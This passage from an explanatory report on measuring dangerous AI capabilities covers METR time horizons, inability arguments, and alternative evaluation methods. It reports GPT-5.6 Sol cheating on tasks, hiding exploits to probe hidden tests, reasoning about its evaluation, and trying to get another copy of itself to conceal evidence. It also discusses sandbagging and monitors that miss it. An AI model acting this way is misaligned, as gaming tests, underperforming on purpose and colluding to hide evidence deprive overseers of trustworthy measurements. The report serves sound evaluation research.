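| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR thought none of these figures changed its conclusion, and it had reasons to prefer the standard figure. The cheating was unambiguous, and checking only the failed tasks for faults is bound to raise the estimate. Still, the last figure is almost twice the first. Scaled in proportion, a projection starting from the last figure would have reached about 26 hours by April 2026, above the 20 hours METR allowed for.

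The software around a model also affects its measured performance. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents, the model's estimated horizon fell below an hour. The tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but an evaluator who had tried only Codex might have underestimated the horizon by a factor of three.

By June 2026, cheating had made one time-horizon measurement nearly useless. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard software. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

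Scoring a cheating run as a failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the task as set, but less sense for measuring whether the model is dangerous. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. For a threat that involves breaking into systems, such a run is closer to a demonstration of the relevant skill than to a failure.

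Refusals are the easiest false failures to deal with, because a developer can test a version of the model without its safety training. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this, on the assumption that attackers might bypass safeguards or steal the weights. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safety training.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to rule out. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it, and proposed training a model on examples of the task to bring out any hidden ability. They noted that this could fail if the examples were poor, or if an attacker such as a state had better ones. METR examined 81 transcripts showing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. However, its automated monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, and METR expected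 that the model could easily recognise a METR task. METR relied more on the fact that its results matched earlier trends, and on OpenAI's assurance that it had not trained the model in ways that would reward hiding its reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol was more concerning. METR observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal the evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that people had noticed these tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer of them, since that model might have learned to hide them.

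A failed step is most informative about a model acting alone, because nobody is there to do the step for it. But a model that might act against its developers also has a reason to fail on purpose, which is a problem for inability arguments. Barnett and Thiergart make the related point that, for misuse, evaluators need to find only what attackers could get out of a model, whereas an autonomous system might use abilities that no human tester managed to elicit.

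### The defence at its strongest

An argument that a model lacks an ability can rest on many failures rather than one. Suppose a model with working tools attempts 59 varied tasks that each take people about 15 minutes, and fails them all without refusing any, despite a serious effort at elicitation. If the tasks are a fair sample, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at fewer than 5% of such tasks.

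A 16-hour threat task is six doublings longer than a 15-minute task. If a model succeeds on 5% of 15-minute tasks, its chance of success at 16 hours would be about 0.1% with METR's typical slope of 0.6, and about 3% with the nearly flat slope from the survey of workplace tasks. Both chances are low, so the argument barely depends on how closely model difficulty follows human time. It requires only the much weaker assumption that models do not get better, on average, as tasks get longer.

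The defender's case is stronger if the model fails the whole band of easy tasks. A single failure in a band that the model mostly passes adds very little, as in the earlier example of a model with a two-hour horizon.

Variety matters because a model may be weak in one field and strong in another. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A 64-fold gap between proxy and threat could disappear if the proxies all came from a field where the model is weak. The 59 tasks must therefore include the kinds of work the threat requires. They should also differ in structure as well as subject, so that a single fault, such as poor memory, does not cause all the failures.

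Expert judgment can strengthen the case if it draws on something other than the same scores. METR's researchers read the transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and gave it two software projects they thought would take a skilled programmer over 20 hours. One was a program to find good times and places for stargazing, and the other was a text adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each. Two projects are a small sample, but they tested long tasks directly, and the results agreed with the horizon.

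An inability argument of this kind works for a model like GPT-2, which fails nearly everything that resembles the threat. It can also work for somewhat stronger models if the threat requires the model to act alone and the band of tasks it fails includes a step it cannot avoid. In its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the UK AI Security Institute similarly considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but expects confidence in it to fall as scores approach the danger thresholds, where doubts about the proxies, the thresholds and sandbagging matter more.

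### Running out of failures

Strong models no longer fail whole bands of easy tasks, and evaluators have struggled to build hard tasks quickly enough. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, appeared in July 2024. Transformer reports that by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged software suite was nearly saturated, with the best models passing almost every task.

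Thresholds set in human hours had the same problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up using experimental software, so Anthropic could no longer cite the test as one the model failed. The result does not show that the model could do other 40-hour tasks, because optimising code gives quick feedback, which suits models.

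Anthropic fell back on asking 16 of its own staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave answers other than "unlikely". After following up with them, Anthropic reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so the risk could still have been large even if all 16 had chosen it. METR also doubted that staff could judge the model's ability accurately, because its own trials had found that people are poor at estimating how much AI affects their work.

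METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations supported this, and Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it similarly relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. These suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, and METR concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research.

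Developers now use inability arguments for fewer threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and relies on safeguards for those risks. It still places all three below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic has moved its threshold for AI research away from task length. By April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording, the policy referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. A model could meet that threshold even if people still did the steps it is bad at.

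Longer tasks can restore some of the lost evidence, but calibrating them takes a lot of effort. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of their time, and models might pass the tasks before the timing was finished. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR instead made comparisons with models already in use. This takes much less effort but works only while each new model is just modestly more capable than the last.

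## What could evaluators use besides human difficulty?

In some of its comparisons, METR measures models against those already in use instead of against people. Evaluators can similarly rank tasks by how earlier models did on them instead of by how long they take people. They can also compare the abilities a task requires with those a model has, test a threat step by step, or measure how much a model helps real people. None of these methods requires assuming that people and models find tasks difficult in the same order, though each depends on something else instead.

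### Difficulty estimated from earlier models

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used item response theory to put tasks from five benchmarks on a single scale of model difficulty. The benchmarks were METR's 170 tasks, Cybench, GDPval, a set of software bugs and a set of machine-learning competitions. BRIDGE adds one number to the Rasch model, a discrimination k for each task, which sets how sharply success depends on ability:

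success = logistic(k × (a − d))

As before, a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. Few models had attempted every benchmark, so Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of the model-task pairs. That was enough for a stable ranking. When they discarded another 70% of the results, the new difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

Model difficulty predicts success much more sharply than human time does. On METR's tasks the discrimination was 3.92, so a model with a 50% chance at one task has about a 2% chance at a task one unit harder. One unit corresponds to 2.26 times the human time, and with METR's usual slope the chance would be 33%. Some of this advantage comes from BRIDGE's method, which fits the difficulties to the same results and counts a task as passed if the model succeeds in at least half of its runs. But if P was easier than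 T for earlier models, a new model's failure on P is better evidence about T than any comparison of human times.

BRIDGE also converts model difficulty into human time. On METR's tasks, the two fit a straight line with an R² of 0.81, but this figure includes tasks of under a minute, so the objection to METR's own 0.83 applies here too. Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict times for Cybench tasks and checked the predictions against contest records. R² fell to 0.45, although 92% of the predictions were between half and double the recorded time. Both figures are possible if the tasks took people fairly similar times, which would leave little variation to explain. Two AI models that estimated the times from the task descriptions ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. An evaluator who relied on such estimates for a threat task would make it look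 harder than it is.

The Cybench check covers only tasks that at least one model had solved. Liu and colleagues dropped the rest because difficulty estimates are unreliable for tasks that every model fails. Those failures set a lower limit on a task's difficulty but no upper limit. A threat task in an inability argument has the same problem, even if evaluators could safely run it. Failures by earlier models are also a poor guide to whether the next model will fail, as AISI's Zero Energy range showed.

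The method also assumes that tasks that were hard for earlier models will be hard for a new one. Tasks fall in much the same order of difficulty for different models, but a developer can change that order by training a model on a new kind of work. The estimates also depend on which tests are included. BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's similar method ranked Gemini 3 Pro higher.

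### Matching demands to abilities

An evaluator can describe what a task requires without anyone having attempted it. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADeLe, a method that does this with 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and its volume. The volume scale separates length from other kinds of difficulty. The task with two thousand invoices in the first section would score high on volume and low on almost everything else.

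1. GPT-4o rates each test question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, following written rubrics. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people.
2. The model under test answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half of them right.
3. A statistical model learns from the ratings which questions the model under test passes, and predicts its results on new ones.

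A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, needs levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model scored 90.5% on the set. Harder olympiad problems need levels of about 4 or 5, and the model scored 13.3% on them.

The profiles can also explain results that are out of order on a single scale. The same model scored slightly lower on GPQA's science questions (59.1%) than on an easier set of olympiad problems (61.8%), although GPQA requires less reasoning. GPQA also requires knowledge of natural and applied science, so an evaluator with both profiles would know that a failure there might come from missing knowledge, and would not treat it as evidence about a threat task that needs mostly reasoning.

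Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that the method assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model passed than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5.

| What the method had to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
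| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This is probably a mistake, because the figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct.

The 0.75 is the relevant figure for safety because a threat task is unlikely to resemble the questions in the battery. At 0.75, if a model passes one task and fails another, the method ranks the two in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that on unfamiliar benchmarks the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by at most 0.06 for the others. It attributes this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models had a fair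 chance of success even at level 5, so the method was trained on few of their failures.

Dangerous tasks are among the hardest, where ADeLe has the least data. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1. ADeLe rates text questions, most of which need a single answer, and nobody has yet shown that its ratings predict whether an agent can finish a multi-day operation. For now, demand profiles are more useful for choosing proxies than for supporting a claim that a model can't do a dangerous task.

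### Testing the steps one at a time

A model acting alone is limited by the necessary step it does worst, so evaluators have good reason to test every step, starting with the ones that matter most. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes collecting representative attacks, asking experts how much of an attacker's resources each stage takes, and focusing on the stages that hinder attackers. This method uses human difficulty only to find where a model's help would matter, not to predict which tasks the model will fail.

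In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed estimating an agent's very low chance of completing a task by splitting the task into steps, which they called milestones. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies the rates. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for a complete success that might happen once in a thousand runs.

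*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) tested the milestone method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. The agents attempted each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimated success rate was consistent with the true rate on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was inconsistent with the true rate on seven, because agents had reached the answer by skipping milestones or completing them in a different order.

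The estimates were too low, which is dangerous in an inability argument because it makes a model seem less capable than it is. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend closely on one another, so the error would probably be larger for a real attack with many possible routes.

The multiplied rates can also mislead when an agent can retry. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates the chance that an agent completes k steps within B attempts, if it has a small chance p of succeeding at each step. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance is roughly B × pᵏ. If the agent keeps its progress after every step, the chance is roughly (B × p)ᵏ ÷ k!, which can be far higher. With four steps, a 5% chance at each and 20 attempts, the exact chance is about 0.01% if the agent has to start over and 1.6% if it keeps its progress.

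This affects how many failures an evaluator needs. Suppose a task has four steps, the model fails ten trials at each, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the model's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If the model gets only one attempt at each step, ten failures per step are more than enough. If it gets 20 attempts in total and keeps its progress, they are too few. A model with a 4.4% chance of success on each attempt at any step would have a 1% chance of finishing, yet it would fail all 40 trials about one time in six. The evaluator would need about 21 failures at each step.

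### How much help gets a model past a failure

When a model never passes a step, the evaluator can help it and record how much help it needed. In Phuong and colleagues' version, the model suggests several next actions, and an expert goes down the list from most to least probable and picks the first that would make progress. Choosing the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information. The estimated chance of success without help is the product of 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)) over all the chosen actions.

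Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were always too low. The formula lowers the estimate for expert help even where the model needs none. It halves the estimate each time the expert accepts the model's first suggestion, so ten actions that the model would always get right still reduce it to 1 in 1,024. A count of bits therefore can't support a claim that a model is unlikely to succeed alone.

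Later studies use a simpler measure, comparing a model's results with and without a fixed hint. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent had to get lamps made in a simulated version of a job that another agent had attempted in the real world. One hint said where to buy parts, who could wire them, and that phone stands worked well but were scarce. It raised the average output of the model Sol from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps. Without the hint, the agent turned down suitable stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget. Almost anyone could have corrected that mistake, so it would not have been an obstacle for a person using the agent.

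Evaluators can find which part of a task is hard for a model by varying the hints they give it and comparing success rates. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on simulated networks with three levels of information. In attacks on websites, knowing where to look raised average success by 12 percentage points, and further detail added three more. In the later stages of an attack, a map of the network made no difference, but information about particular weaknesses added 13 points. Evaluators can then ask whether the attackers in their threat model would have the helpful information anyway.

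Partial scores can be misleading, though. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent doing an office planning task scored 0.31 without help, 0.62 when given the correct data, and 0.85 when given the right method but not the data. Even when it scored 0.85, its final answer was wrong because it had applied the right method to its own incorrect figures.

Hints also depend on the evaluator, who knows the solution and may reveal more than an attacker could. A poor hint makes the model look further from success than it is. When testing for misuse, a cautious evaluator gives the model all the help that the attacker in the threat model could plausibly provide, and claims inability only if the model still fails.

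### Trials with people

Evaluators can also measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists human uplift trials alongside tests of the model alone. Participants in a trial can do the steps that the model is bad at, so evaluators don't have to guess how a person and a model would divide the work.

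But trials still rely on proxies, so the evaluator has to assume that help with harmless work would carry over to the real task. The Google DeepMind paper points out that the danger threshold can also be vague, since someone must decide how much help is "meaningful".

The larger problem is that trials need many participants and take a long time. Even the laboratory trial described earlier, with 153 participants, couldn't rule out a substantial effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 435 people in each group. By the time it finished, the developer would probably have a better model. Trials are therefore more practical for single steps that a reasonable share of participants can complete, or for occasionally checking whether cheaper tests are accurate. They don't measure what a model could do alone.

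### Setting a margin for human time

Evaluators will keep using human time because it is often the only thing they can estimate about a threat task. They can at least measure how well it predicts model difficulty in the threat's field before relying on it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's model difficulty against its human time, with a fitted curve and a band showing how far from the curve a task from a new family is likely to fall. The band is a better guide than the points because their method pulls each point towards the curve, most strongly for tasks with few results, which can make the tasks look closer to the curve than they really are.

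From there, an evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. Collect tasks from the threat domain, of many kinds and lengths, timed by the sort of people who will estimate the threat task. Run several models on them with serious elicitation.
2. Estimate each task's model difficulty in log-odds and plot it against the logarithm of human time. Find the rise in difficulty per doubling, m, and the scatter around the curve, s. If the curve is nearly flat or the scatter swamps the rise, stop there.
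3. Choose the highest acceptable chance of success on the threat task and the confidence required, then calculate how far beyond the model's time horizon the threat task must be.
4. Report every inversion, with both human times, how the evaluator obtained them, the number of runs and the apparent cause.

If the curve is straight, the margin in step 3 is

margin in doublings = (L + z × s) ÷ m

where L is the log-odds of failure at the acceptable success rate (2.94 for a 5% chance of success) and z comes from the normal distribution (1.645 for 95% confidence).

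The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has 60 hacking tasks from 30 families, which take humans from 5 minutes to 16 hours and are spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty for AI models rises by 0.9 with each doubling of human time, with a scatter of 1.5, which gives an R² of about 0.63. The new model has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes, and experts think the threat task would take a human 16 hours.

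With a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the margin is (2.94 + 1.645 × 1.5) ÷ 0.9, or six doublings, so the threat task would have to take 64 times as long as the model's horizon, or 32 hours. This assumes the experts' estimate is exact. If 80% of such estimates are correct to within a factor of four, as METR found for its own researchers, the effective scatter rises from 1.5 to about 2.05, which increases the margin.

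| Requirement | Margin | Shortest threat task |
|---|---|---|
| Success below 5%, 95% confidence, exact time | 64 times | 32 hours |
| The same, with an expert's estimate | 130 times | 65 hours |
| Success below 1%, 99% confidence, expert's estimate | 1,400 times | 680 hours |

The 16-hour threat task is too short for any of these. It is five doublings beyond the model's horizon, and the model would have about a 1% chance of completing a typical task of that length. But the threat task might be unusually easy for models, or shorter than the experts think. Allowing for both, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the model's chance of completing the threat task is below about 25%.

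A longer threat task would extend the margin beyond the available data. The longest task in the plot takes 16 hours, so a margin that ends at 65 hours depends on the curve staying straight past that point. To keep the whole margin within the tested range, the evaluator would need longer tasks or a weaker model, one with a horizon of about seven minutes or less.

The model passed 24 of the tasks and failed 36, which gives 864 pairs of one passed and one failed task. Of these pairs, 155 (18%) are inversions, in which the model failed the task that takes people less time. In the inversion with the largest time gap, it failed a 10-minute task in every run and passed one that takes people six hours. The transcripts suggest this happened because the six-hour task let the model test each change within seconds, while the 10-minute task gave no feedback until the end.

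If the threat task also gives quick feedback, the evaluator should start from a horizon measured only on quick-feedback tasks, not the 30-minute horizon. If that horizon is four hours, the threat task is only two doublings longer, and the model's expected chance of completing it is about 20%.
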